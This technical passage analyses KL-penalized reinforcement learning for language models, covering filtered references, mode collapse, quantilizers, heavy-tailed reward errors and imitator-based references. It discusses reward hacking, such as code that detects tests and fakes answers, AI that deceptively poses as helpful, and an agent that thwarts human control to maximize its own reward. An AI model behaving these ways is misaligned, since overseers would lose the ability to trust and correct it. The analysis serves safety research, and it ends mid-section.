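The target is easiest to examine when the reward is 1 for outputs that pass a check and 0 for the rest. If the reference passes a fraction s of the time, the target's pass rate is

$$\frac{s\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-s)+s\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

If β is 0.2, then e^(1/β) is e⁵, or about 148. If the reference passes 1% of the time, the passing outputs have a total weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 and the failing outputs keep their weight of 0.99, so the target passes 1.48/2.47, or about 60%, of the time. Each passing output becomes about 60 times as likely as before, and each failing output falls to about 40% of its former probability. The table gives the results for other values of β with the same reference.

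| β | Target's pass rate | KL divergence from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 100% | approaching 4.61 |

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) points out that the same β leads to very different pass rates for different references. To reach a pass rate of 90%, developers need a β of about 0.23 if the reference passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. He suggests choosing the desired pass rate and computing β from it.

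The formula also shows why the choice of reference matters when training runs in rounds. If each round uses the previous round's result as its reference, the exponents add. Five rounds with β = 1, each reaching its optimum, give the same policy as a single round with β = 0.2. No round moves the policy far from its own reference, but together they raise the pass rate from 1% to 60%. The safety argument depends on the distance from the original reference.

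With no penalty at all, a pass/fail reward leaves the outcome open. A policy that repeats one passing output gets a perfect score, and so does one that keeps all the variety of the reference's passing outputs. Dymetman shows how the penalty breaks the tie. Let p* be the *filtered reference*, which is the reference conditioned on passing. For any policy q that always passes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_*)+\log\frac{1}{s}$$

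The last term is the same for all such policies, so the one closest to the reference is p*. As β approaches zero, the target converges to p*.

Each output's probability under the target approaches its probability under p*. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, also goes to zero. Here it equals the target's remaining failure rate, which is 40% at β = 0.2 and 0.4% at β = 0.1. Dymetman also proves that KL(p* ‖ target) goes to zero, a result he believes is new.

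But the divergence in the other direction, KL(target ‖ p*), is infinite for every positive β, because the target always gives failing outputs some probability and p* gives them none. KL-penalized training minimizes the divergence in this direction. An ordinary language model gives every possible text some probability, so its divergence from p* is also infinite, and developers can't use p* as the training target. They can only aim at the reweighted distribution and make β smaller.

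### What training reaches instead

Making β smaller has a drawback when the network cannot represent the target. Two policies' objectives differ by the difference in their pass rates minus β times the difference in their divergences from the reference. As β shrinks, even a small advantage in pass rate outweighs a large difference in divergence. A network can learn to repeat one passing answer much more easily than it can learn to reproduce the reference's exact proportions among all passing answers. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checks no standard language model can reproduce those proportions. He concludes that a small β tends to push training toward a few memorized answers, though he presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

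He illustrates it with a model small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are the 27 sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The policy cannot use the first symbol when it chooses the last. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it produced 000 in 97% of cases. The filtered reference gives about 49% of its probability to the six passing sequences whose middle symbol differs from the other two, which the policy almost never produced.

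Policies with the same restriction could have stayed much closer to the filtered reference but would have passed less often. The one that Dymetman found by minimizing KL(p* ‖ policy) passed only about 39% of the time, little better than the reference's 35%. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between coverage and accuracy, in which a small β favors accuracy almost entirely. Collapse also occurred without the restriction when training started from the reference with a small β, because the reward pulled the policy toward a single answer before it could get near the target. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced this collapse.

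Larger models show a similar pattern. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Dymetman cites several experiments in which RLVR made a single attempt more likely to succeed but made it less likely that at least one of many attempts would, sometimes leaving the trained model below the base model.

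Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence, which favors concentrating on one region of the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward. It holds that the penalty only counteracts this goal, and does so only if developers tune it carefully. The two explanations are compatible. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), which Dymetman co-wrote, shows that when β is small, the reward term dominates the training signal even if the target itself is varied.

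Some loss of variety is harmless, because a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer distinct answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes this point and proposes applying the KL constraint only to the distribution of correct outputs. On several mathematics datasets, this worked better than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

### How safe is filtered human text?

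If training reaches its target, the main safety benefit is that the policy preserves the reference's proportions among outputs with equal rewards. Suppose the reference solves a programming problem honestly in 0.9% of attempts, and in another 0.1% writes code that detects the tests and fakes the right answers. Both kinds of program pass and earn the same reward. Maximizing reward alone could produce a policy that cheats every time, but the target policy produces nine honest solutions for every cheat, whatever the value of β.

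This protection depends on cheating and honest programs earning equal reward. With β = 0.1, cheating programs become as common as honest ones if their reward is only 0.22 points higher. Collapse can also remove the protection, because a network may learn one trick that works unchanged on many problems more easily than a separate honest solution to each. In Dymetman's experiment, copying the previous symbol was likewise the easiest way to pass.

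It is also uncertain whether a network that matches the target's probabilities still works internally as a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* defines the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* as the claim that RLHF produces a predictive model conditioned on something, rather than an agent that seeks high reward and might deceive people to get it. The paper rates the hypothesis as plausible but uncertain. Predicting people already requires machinery for modeling how they pursue goals, and training for helpfulness might keep that machinery while discarding the rest of the predictor. A KL penalty could help prevent this by forcing the model to remain capable of more general prediction. If Korbak and colleagues' result held in practice, the penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true, but mode collapse is a known departure from that result, and there may be others.

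Even if RLHF only conditions the model, it may condition it on the wrong thing. High scores for helpfulness fit both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The reward does not distinguish between them, so how much of each the target distribution contains depends on their proportions in the reference model.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn regards a conditioned generative model as the natural way to build a quantilizer, since nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution explicitly. A developer could prompt a model of human text with the statement that a good person wants to accomplish some task and is about to describe how, then sample several continuations and keep the best. A single sample would be roughly as safe as a person's plan but no more powerful, so it would be very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve quantum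 chemistry.

Filtering harder makes the plans more capable, but Jermyn sees two dangers. The model may simulate people more capable than anyone alive, whose plans are far from the ordinary behavior that made the distribution trustworthy. It may also produce the output of something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. He therefore thinks quantilizing adds little safety to a generative model.

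The commenter who replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than non-generative systems added that this holds only if the training distribution is safe and the task does not require much filtering. Both positions can be right because they use different baselines. Training toward the KL target is safer than maximizing the same reward freely, but riskier than leaving the reference model unchanged, though it produces a more capable model.

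Prompts also weaken the guarantee. Carey observes that a language model can be seen as a quantilizer over human text, with q equal to the probability that a person would write the given prompt. That probability is tiny for almost any specific prompt, which makes the guarantee very weak. If people would write a prompt once in a billion documents, harm could be a billion times more common in the continuations than in human text as a whole. The KL penalty doesn't remove this factor, because it only measures departures from the reference model's response to the prompt. The average harmlessness of human writing is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond harmlessly to an unusual request.

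### The reward and the reference as assumptions

The Bayesian account takes the reward and the reference as given. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy and inherits the disagreements of its labelers. The labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' data agreed with one another only 68% of the time. Korbak and colleagues also say that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

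The quality of a Bayesian update depends on its prior and its evidence. If the reference model can produce dangerous outputs that earn high rewards, the correct posterior makes those outputs more likely. The identity also holds when the reward is completely wrong. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally trained a model with a reversed reward, and that run still had a well-defined target, namely the reference model's text conditioned on labelers strongly disliking it.

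## The view that the penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed

The Bayesian account depends on a target distribution that exists only if Z, the reference policy's average of e^(r/β), is finite. If the probability of very high rewards falls too slowly as the reward increases, Z is infinite and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, while being no more useful than the reference. They named the phenomenon after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

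They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. Let F̄(x) be the probability that the reference produces an output with a reward above x. The reward is *heavy-tailed* if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,\bar F(x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0$$

A reward is *heavy-tailed* if F̄(x), the probability that it exceeds x, shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails, while the normal and exponential distributions have light ones. A reward above 1,000 comes up once in a billion outputs if F̄(x) = x⁻³, but only once in about 10⁴³⁴ if F̄(x) = e⁻ˣ.

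### High reward at almost no divergence

By Theorem 1, for any heavy-tailed reward distribution Q with a finite mean, there is another distribution with both an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from Q.

The proof constructs one. Choose a threshold t and a constant c smaller than t. Scale up the probability of every reward above t by the same factor, until together they have probability c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. The rewards above t now contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the mean, however large t is. The KL divergence is

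$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}+\Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}$$

The second term goes to zero as t grows. The first term is at most (c/t) × ln(1/F̄(t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/F̄(t)) eventually stays below a × t for any positive number a, however small. The first term therefore eventually stays below a × c, so it goes to zero too. The divergence goes to zero while the mean stays raised, and the increase in the mean can be any size because c can be any number.

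The table applies this construction with c = 10 to three tails. The figures are original calculations from the formula above.

| Tail of the reference's rewards | Rise in mean reward | KL at t = 1,000, in nats | KL at t = 100,000, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁻³ (heavy) | about 15 | 0.15 | 0.0024 |
| Exponential, e⁻ˣ (light) | about 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Standard normal (light) | about 10 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

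As the threshold moves further out, the KL divergence needed for the same gain falls if the tail is heavy, stays near 10 nats if it is exponential, and grows without limit if it is normal.

The construction works because KL divergence averages the log of the probability ratio between the two policies and does not cap the ratio itself. At t = 100,000, the new policy produces the extreme outputs once in 10,000 times and the reference produces them once in 10¹⁵ times, so the maximum ratio is 10¹¹. A 0.1-quantilizer, whose maximum ratio is 10, would raise the mean reward by only about 1.7 here, even though its KL divergence is about 2.3 nats.

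Theorem 2 is the counterpart for light tails. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, limiting the KL divergence also limits its mean, and the mean approaches its value under the reference as the divergence goes to zero. For a normally distributed quantity, a divergence of d nats can move the mean by at most √(2d) standard deviations, or 0.07 standard deviations at 0.0024 nats.

### From rewards to language models

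A language model affects its reward only through the tokens it generates, and the penalty applies to its token probabilities. Theorem 3 extends the result to this setting. It uses the facts that adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof multiplies the reference's probability for each whole text by a factor from Theorem 1 that depends only on the text's reward. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and reference distributions over texts equals the divergence between their reward distributions. A policy can reproduce the new distribution by picking each token with its probability under that distribution, given the text so far. If the reference's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, this yields a policy with arbitrarily high average reward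 and arbitrarily low KL divergence from the reference.

Suppose now that true utility is light-tailed and that the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. By Theorem 3, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the KL divergence goes to zero. By Theorem 2, true utility then approaches a value no higher than the reference's. This corollary, catastrophic Goodhart, doesn't require the error to be independent of utility. No choice of β prevents it, because for any fixed β the penalty goes to zero with the divergence.

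The proof does not cover cases where an agent can't produce each outcome with exactly the probability it wants. An agent acting in the world may be in this position, because it often can't control what its actions lead to.

### When optimization still helps

In the positive result, Theorem 4, the true utility of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero, provided that true utility and error are independent and light-tailed and true utility has no upper limit. The formal statement omits independence, but Kwa and colleagues list it as an assumption when discussing the theorem's limitations. The result also requires tails that shrink faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's do, because with an exponential tail Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.

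The KL optimum multiplies the probability of an output with utility V and error X by e^((V+X)/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the policy favors high utility exactly as it would if there were no error. If utility and error are normal with mean 0 and variances 4 and 1, their averages under the optimal policy are 4/β and 1/β, so utility makes up four-fifths of the gain in proxy reward, whatever the value of β.

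Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with conditioning, which means sampling from the reference and keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. Both assume that error and utility are independent, and both describe how the average utility of the kept outputs changes as the threshold rises. In Theorem 5, this average returns to the reference's average if the error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and utility has a sufficiently lighter tail. In Theorem 6, it goes to infinity if the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and utility has no upper limit.

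Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors differ in how strongly a high score indicates high utility. If the probability of an error above x falls as x⁻³ and the threshold is 1,000, an output with 2 extra points of utility is only about 0.6% more likely to pass, because an error above 998 is nearly as rare as one above 1,000. If the error is standard normal and the threshold is only 10, the same 2 points make an output about 80 million times as likely to pass.

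So extreme quantilization, like the KL penalty, stops being useful. But at any fixed q, a quantilizer still has its cost bound, and with independent errors its average utility can't fall below the reference's. Kwa's May 2024 forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier version of the argument, lists capping the maximum ratio, as quantilizers do, among the ways to keep utility positive when errors are heavy-tailed.

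The paper also tests the idea on best-of-n, drawing utility and error from known distributions, with n up to 65,536. With normal error, utility rose steadily with n. In five of six cases with lognormal or moderately heavy power-law error, utility rose at first, then began to decline when n was around 100 or 1,000. With extremely heavy-tailed error, utility never rose significantly above zero.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) assumed that true utility is bounded and that the error is independent of it. They found that as n grows, best-of-n approaches the highest possible utility if the error is normal, and returns to the reference's average if the error is heavy-tailed. An exponential tail falls between these cases, and utility rises to a plateau. For example, suppose half of the reference's answers are correct, correct answers earn 1 point more than wrong ones, and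 the error's tail shrinks like e⁻ˣ. By their formula, best-of-n can't get more than about 73% of answers right, no matter how many samples it draws.

### Are the tails of real reward models heavy?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They measured the tails of the reward because nobody can observe the error separately. A light-tailed reward usually implies a light-tailed error, though heavy tails in utility and error could in principle cancel.

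Kwa and colleagues first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Pythia's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous. One outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light one. They then had the chat model Llama 2 7B write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's scores for these looked approximately normal. They give this second test more weight because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that picks tokens at random.

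Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also ran a search algorithm that alters a sequence token by token to raise its reward. The best sequence it found for Starling scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the chat model's own text. The chat model's log-probability for that sequence was about −1,340. Suppose a policy produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the chat model. Its KL divergence would be

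$$0.01\times(\ln 0.01+1339.70)\approx 13.35\ \text{nats}$$

and its average reward would rise by 0.01 × 2.57, or about 0.026. With β = 0.1, it would pay a penalty of 1.3 points for that gain. The same divergence would pay for a quantilizer that keeps only the best output in about 630,000.

The sequence incurred such a large KL penalty because it was close to gibberish. At about 10 nats per token, it was roughly as improbable under the chat model as tokens picked at random. A KL penalty deters this kind of exploit well but gives much less protection against a high-scoring output that reads like ordinary text.

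These tests are reassuring about the two models but not conclusive. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find much higher rewards. A sample of 16,000 texts also provides little information about outputs rarer than about one in 16,000, and strong optimization can make such outputs common. According to the forum post, heavy tails are much more likely when rewards depend on real-world outcomes in open-ended environments.

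Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy specifically to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, its rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, despite a KL penalty. They measured rewards on the trained policy's outputs, whereas the theorem concerns rewards on the reference policy's outputs. The result therefore shows that exploitable outputs exist, but not how often the reference policy produces them.

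### Would training find such a policy?

Theorem 3 shows that a policy with high reward and little divergence exists, but training has to reach it by sampling outputs and reinforcing those that score well. In the heavy-tailed example above, only one in a billion of the reference policy's outputs earns a reward over 1,000, so a training run that starts from the reference would probably never sample one. Kwa and colleagues concede that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case true utility might grow too.

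Kwa and colleagues expect a worse outcome when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β during training. In their informal model, a policy can change the quality of its ordinary outputs and the frequency and size of its extreme errors. To gain reward without adding divergence, it makes the extreme errors larger and offsets the added divergence by reducing either their frequency or the quality of its ordinary outputs. Once the average reward is large, almost all of it comes from the extreme errors, so the policy loses less reward by reducing quality than by reducing frequency. Utility should then end up near the reference policy's level. This argument about incentives is plausible, but Kwa and colleagues don't prove it.

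A reader of the forum post objected that training can only reinforce extreme outputs it encounters, so developers could see them too, and that rewards large enough to change a policy despite their rarity should be trivial to spot as outliers. Kwa accepted the criticism and changed a claim that detection could be "impossible" to say "difficult". He remained concerned about future forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent might work out how to get extreme rewards without having produced the outputs in training, or might learn in ways that people cannot inspect. The objection is strong for present-day training, where every reward is logged. It is weaker after deployment, since a policy that misbehaves once in 10,000 outputs looks normal to almost everyone who uses it.

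In one experiment, training did find the errors. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model as the true utility and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the sum, with a KL penalty that adjusted itself toward a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more instances of "the" than usual. Later it wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The error was easy to discover because each additional "the" raised the reward a little, whereas an exploit that works only when the whole output is exactly right gives no reward for partial progress. The final outputs were also plainly abnormal, while outputs from the policies in Theorem 3 look ordinary nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented the result.

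Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with a more natural error. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a small reward model's scores, raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power with the sign kept. This preserves the ranking of outputs but makes the extreme scores enormous. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for true utility. As the policy moved away from the reference, the training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed.

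The transformation changes the scale of the rewards as well as the tail, which complicates the result. At the eighth power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but β stayed at 1, so the penalty was also weak relative to the rewards. Zhang and colleagues say they built the heavy tails to test the mechanism, not because they believe the original reward model has them. They accept the theoretical result about KL divergence, but prove that limiting the Rényi divergence instead does limit the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

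### Errors can do damage without heavy tails

Theorems 1 and 3 do not apply to rewards with an upper limit, including the pass/fail rewards of RLVR, for which the KL optimum's maximum ratio is capped. Strictly speaking, they do not apply to any language model, since there are finitely many texts of limited length, so the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to its limit.

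Developers can also limit the reward, as researchers training systems on Atari games did by clipping each change in score to between −1 and 1. When the true stakes are heavy-tailed, however, clipping removes important differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

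Reward hacking can also occur when rewards are bounded. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model with one good output, which scores 0 on both true utility and the proxy, and a set of bad outputs, which have a true utility of −1 but score higher than the good output on the proxy. Suppose that the reference produces a bad output once in 1,000 times and the proxy gives it 1 point. The KL optimum then produces bad outputs 0.27% of the time at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, true utility is close to its minimum and far below the reference's level. The proxy's average error on the reference's outputs is only 0.002 points, so checking a sample of them would probably not reveal the problem.

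This example violates the independence assumption, because the error is large exactly where utility is low. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. Under Theorem 4, heavy optimization is never harmful when errors are light-tailed and independent, yet true performance declined under heavy optimization in earlier experiments. They think dependence between error and utility is the likely explanation, but allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models in those experiments had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

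The obvious ways to weaken the assumption don't work. In one counterexample, true utility is standard normal. The error averages zero at every level of utility, has a variance of 4 when utility is within 1 point of the mean, and is zero otherwise. Neither the utility nor the error is heavy-tailed, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the outputs above it therefore returns to zero. Gui and colleagues prove a stronger version for bounded utility. If a normal error has its largest variance at some level of utility, best-of-n selects outputs at that level as n grows, even when it is the worst level.

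They also looked for such failures in real data, pairing 13 learned reward models with five tasks whose answers a program can check. In six of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of outputs was correct less often than the average output. All six involved writing code. One used a Starling 7B reward model, from the same family in which Kwa and colleagues had found apparently light tails. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs with this model lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. With another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the share was highest when choosing the higher-scoring of two programs, and 5.9 points below that peak when choosing the highest-scoring of 32. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns for bounded utility, which include these two, a decline and a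 rise followed by a decline, as well as steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery.

The spread of the highest scores predicted these failures worse than chance, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure of how often the top-scoring outputs were correct scored 0.98, and the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking outputs did almost as well. These results are for best-of-n with at most 32 samples, not for training with a KL penalty. They still make light-tailed scores less reassuring, because a reward model can have unremarkable scores and rank bad outputs at the top.

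Some later work uses "heavy-tailed" in a different sense. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) recommend more cautious selection when rewards are heavy-tailed. But they rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and use "heavy tail" to mean that many outputs score close to the maximum. Their results are therefore not evidence for or against the theorems about rare, enormous errors.

### How catastrophic is it?

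In the corollary, true utility ends up no higher than the reference's. If the two are equal, the policy is about as useful as the reference and, on average, about as harmful. Developers have wasted their training run, but a designer who trusted the reference has lost little safety. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieved nothing, regardless of how much harm the policy does.

The policy is sure to be that harmless only if harm is light-tailed too, because otherwise Theorem 2 doesn't limit how far the average harm can rise. If some harms are rare but enormous, Theorem 1 applies to harm as well as to reward, and a policy very close to the reference can have arbitrarily low utility. When a reader asked what happens if utility and error are both heavy-tailed, Kwa answered that the result could be anything, because a limit on KL divergence basically doesn't restrict the average of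 a heavy-tailed quantity. He expected the outcome to depend mostly on how good or bad the outputs with extreme errors are.

In the example with t = 100,000, suppose each extreme output does a million points of harm. The reference produces an extreme output once in 10¹⁵ times, so its expected harm is a billionth of a point. The policy that is 0.0024 nats away produces one once in 10,000 times, so its expected harm is 100 points. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise the expected harm to at most a hundred-millionth of a point.

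## The view that a learned imitator is an unsafe reference

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines problems with the reference policy, rather than with the reward as the heavy-tail theorems do. It argues that an agent can stay close to a model trained to imitate a trusted person and still do things the person would never do.

The argument involves three policies. The trusted policy τ is what the person would do. The imitator ξ, which serves as the reference policy, is a model that has learned to predict the person's actions from a record of past ones. The agent π maximizes reward under a limit on its KL divergence from ξ. In a language model, τ is the behavior of the people who wrote the training text, ξ is the base model, and π is the fine-tuned model. Designers need to trust the person only to avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear.

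### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose the person always calls heads. The imitator has been trained on only a few calls and assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that the person never calls tails and that the person calls tails 2% of the time. It therefore gives tails a probability of 1%. The imitator is a good model by the usual measure of imitation, KL(τ‖ξ), which is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it. But the agent calls tails 1% of the time and the person never does, so KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

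This is a version of the paper's Proposition 1. KL(π‖τ) can be infinite however small KL(π‖ξ) and KL(τ‖ξ) are. An infinite divergence overstates how bad a 1% chance of tails is, but with a budget of 1 nat, the agent can call tails 36% of the time.

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence shows where the protection goes missing:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\xi(y)}{\tau(y)}\right]$$

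A KL budget limits only the first term. The second term measures how far the imitator overestimates the person's probability for each output, averaged over the agent's outputs. Training keeps the imitator's errors small on things the person actually does, but the agent picks outputs for their reward and can favor those whose probability the imitator has badly overestimated.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

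A better imitator might be expected to make the second term harmless. Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal one leaves a gap.

Their ideal is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight, and Bayes' rule then adjusts the weights as data arrive. The *description length* of anything is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, but theorists use it to study what a very careful and open-minded reasoner would conclude.

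In the paper's setting, trusted people choose the first actions, and the agent then takes over for the rest of one long run without resets. For any hypothesis ν about the people and any event E that has not happened yet, one can construct a second hypothesis, ν′, that matches ν until E happens and from then on predicts whatever actions maximize the agent's reward. E could be, for example, the first time that the next action would probably send an email to the White House.

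A program for ν′ needs the program for ν, a description of E, a description of the reward, and some code for finding a good policy. If the last three add Δ bits, the starting weight of ν′ is at least 2^−Δ times that of ν. The record of past actions can't change this ratio, because the two hypotheses predicted all of it identically.

Every hypothesis has a twin of this kind. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the same reward-maximizing policy π*. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions, so for every sequence of actions a,

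$$\xi(a)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2\ \text{nats}$$

This is Theorem 1, which the paper states with the looser bound Δ/log 2. If Δ is 40 bits, switching to π* incurs a KL penalty of at most 27.7 nats in total over all the agent's remaining actions, whether there are a hundred or a billion. The bound does not depend on how the people themselves behave. Even if they would never do anything like π*, the imitator must still assign it some probability, because it has no data on what they do after E.

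Cohen and colleagues expect the code for search and Bayes' rule to be short, but they don't estimate Δ. A realistic program might need 1,000 bits, which would put the limit at 693 nats. Even a tight KL budget doesn't protect completely, because the agent can switch at random. If it switches with probability x and otherwise imitates, its KL divergence is at most x times what it would be if it always switched. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows a switching probability of at least 36% if Δ is 40 bits and at least 1.4% if Δ is 1,000 bits.

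A penalty has a different weakness because it applies to the switch only once, while the agent keeps collecting reward. With β = 0.1, the penalty for 27.7 nats is about 2.8 points, and an agent that gains an extra hundredth of a point per action makes up for it in 277 actions.

Theorem 1 implies danger only with the further premise that policies with near-maximal reward are unsafe. The paper's main case is an agent acting in the real world that could get the highest reward by thwarting human control and setting its own reward to the maximum from then on. If that is the only way to get near-maximal reward permanently, and the agent is clever enough to see it, then π* is catastrophic and the KL limit may not prevent the catastrophe. The theorem is less worrying if high reward usually comes from good work.

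Capping the reward, one remedy for heavy-tailed errors, changes nothing here because the paper's utility function already lies between 0 and 1. Capping the maximum ratio, as a quantilizer does, still helps, but the bound on harm is now relative to the imitator. It does not limit how much more likely a disaster is under the imitator than under the person.

The imitator is much less dangerous by itself, since it would make the switch only with the probability it assigns to doing so. In a separate paper, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. The problem arises when an optimizer searches the imitator's low-probability actions for ones that earn high reward.

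### Why more data helps so slowly

With more data, the imitator predicts better in situations like those it has seen. Theorem 1 is about situations it has not seen, and more data reduces those only as simple events occur and stop being new. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing to happen to an adult in the past month with the simplest new thing to happen to a baby in its second month. The adult's takes longer to describe. Likewise, the simplest event that is new to the imitator takes longer to describe after more training data, so Δ is larger and the agent needs more nats of KL divergence.

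According to their Proposition 2, the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "the step count reaches T", each of which happens only once. Some enormous values of T, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have short descriptions, so a simple event still lies ahead however long the record is. The agent can imitate the person until that event without adding any KL divergence, and keep its whole KL budget for afterwards.

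The proposition doesn't limit how long an event may take to occur, and no machine will run until step 10¹⁰⁰. For events that occur sooner, the paper relies on an analogy with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This is decent evidence that new situations keep arising, but it doesn't show how many bits it takes to describe them.

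One component of Δ depends on the record in another way. The search for a good policy needs a target value so that it can stop, and specifying the target involves the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. Cohen and colleagues call this component harder to understand, and note that designers of the twin hypothesis can choose the target to make the number simple. By a rough calculation, a rounded version needs about as many bits as its exponent does, which is about 40 for a record containing a trillion bits of surprise, so the component grows only logarithmically with the total surprise in the record.

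The paper also compares KL divergence with total variation distance, and finds that total variation distance does worse, even when the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitation. Moving a percentage point of probability uses up the same amount of a total variation limit wherever it goes, so the optimal policy increases the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, as Theorem 2 proves. Even a small limit would let an agent sometimes take a reward-maximizing action that the person never takes. A finite limit on KL divergence rules this out, because the divergence is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that is impossible under the reference.

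### The silent teacher

To test whether anything similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. Each time the student finished a reply, a small sentiment classifier scored it from 0 to 1 for positive tone, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

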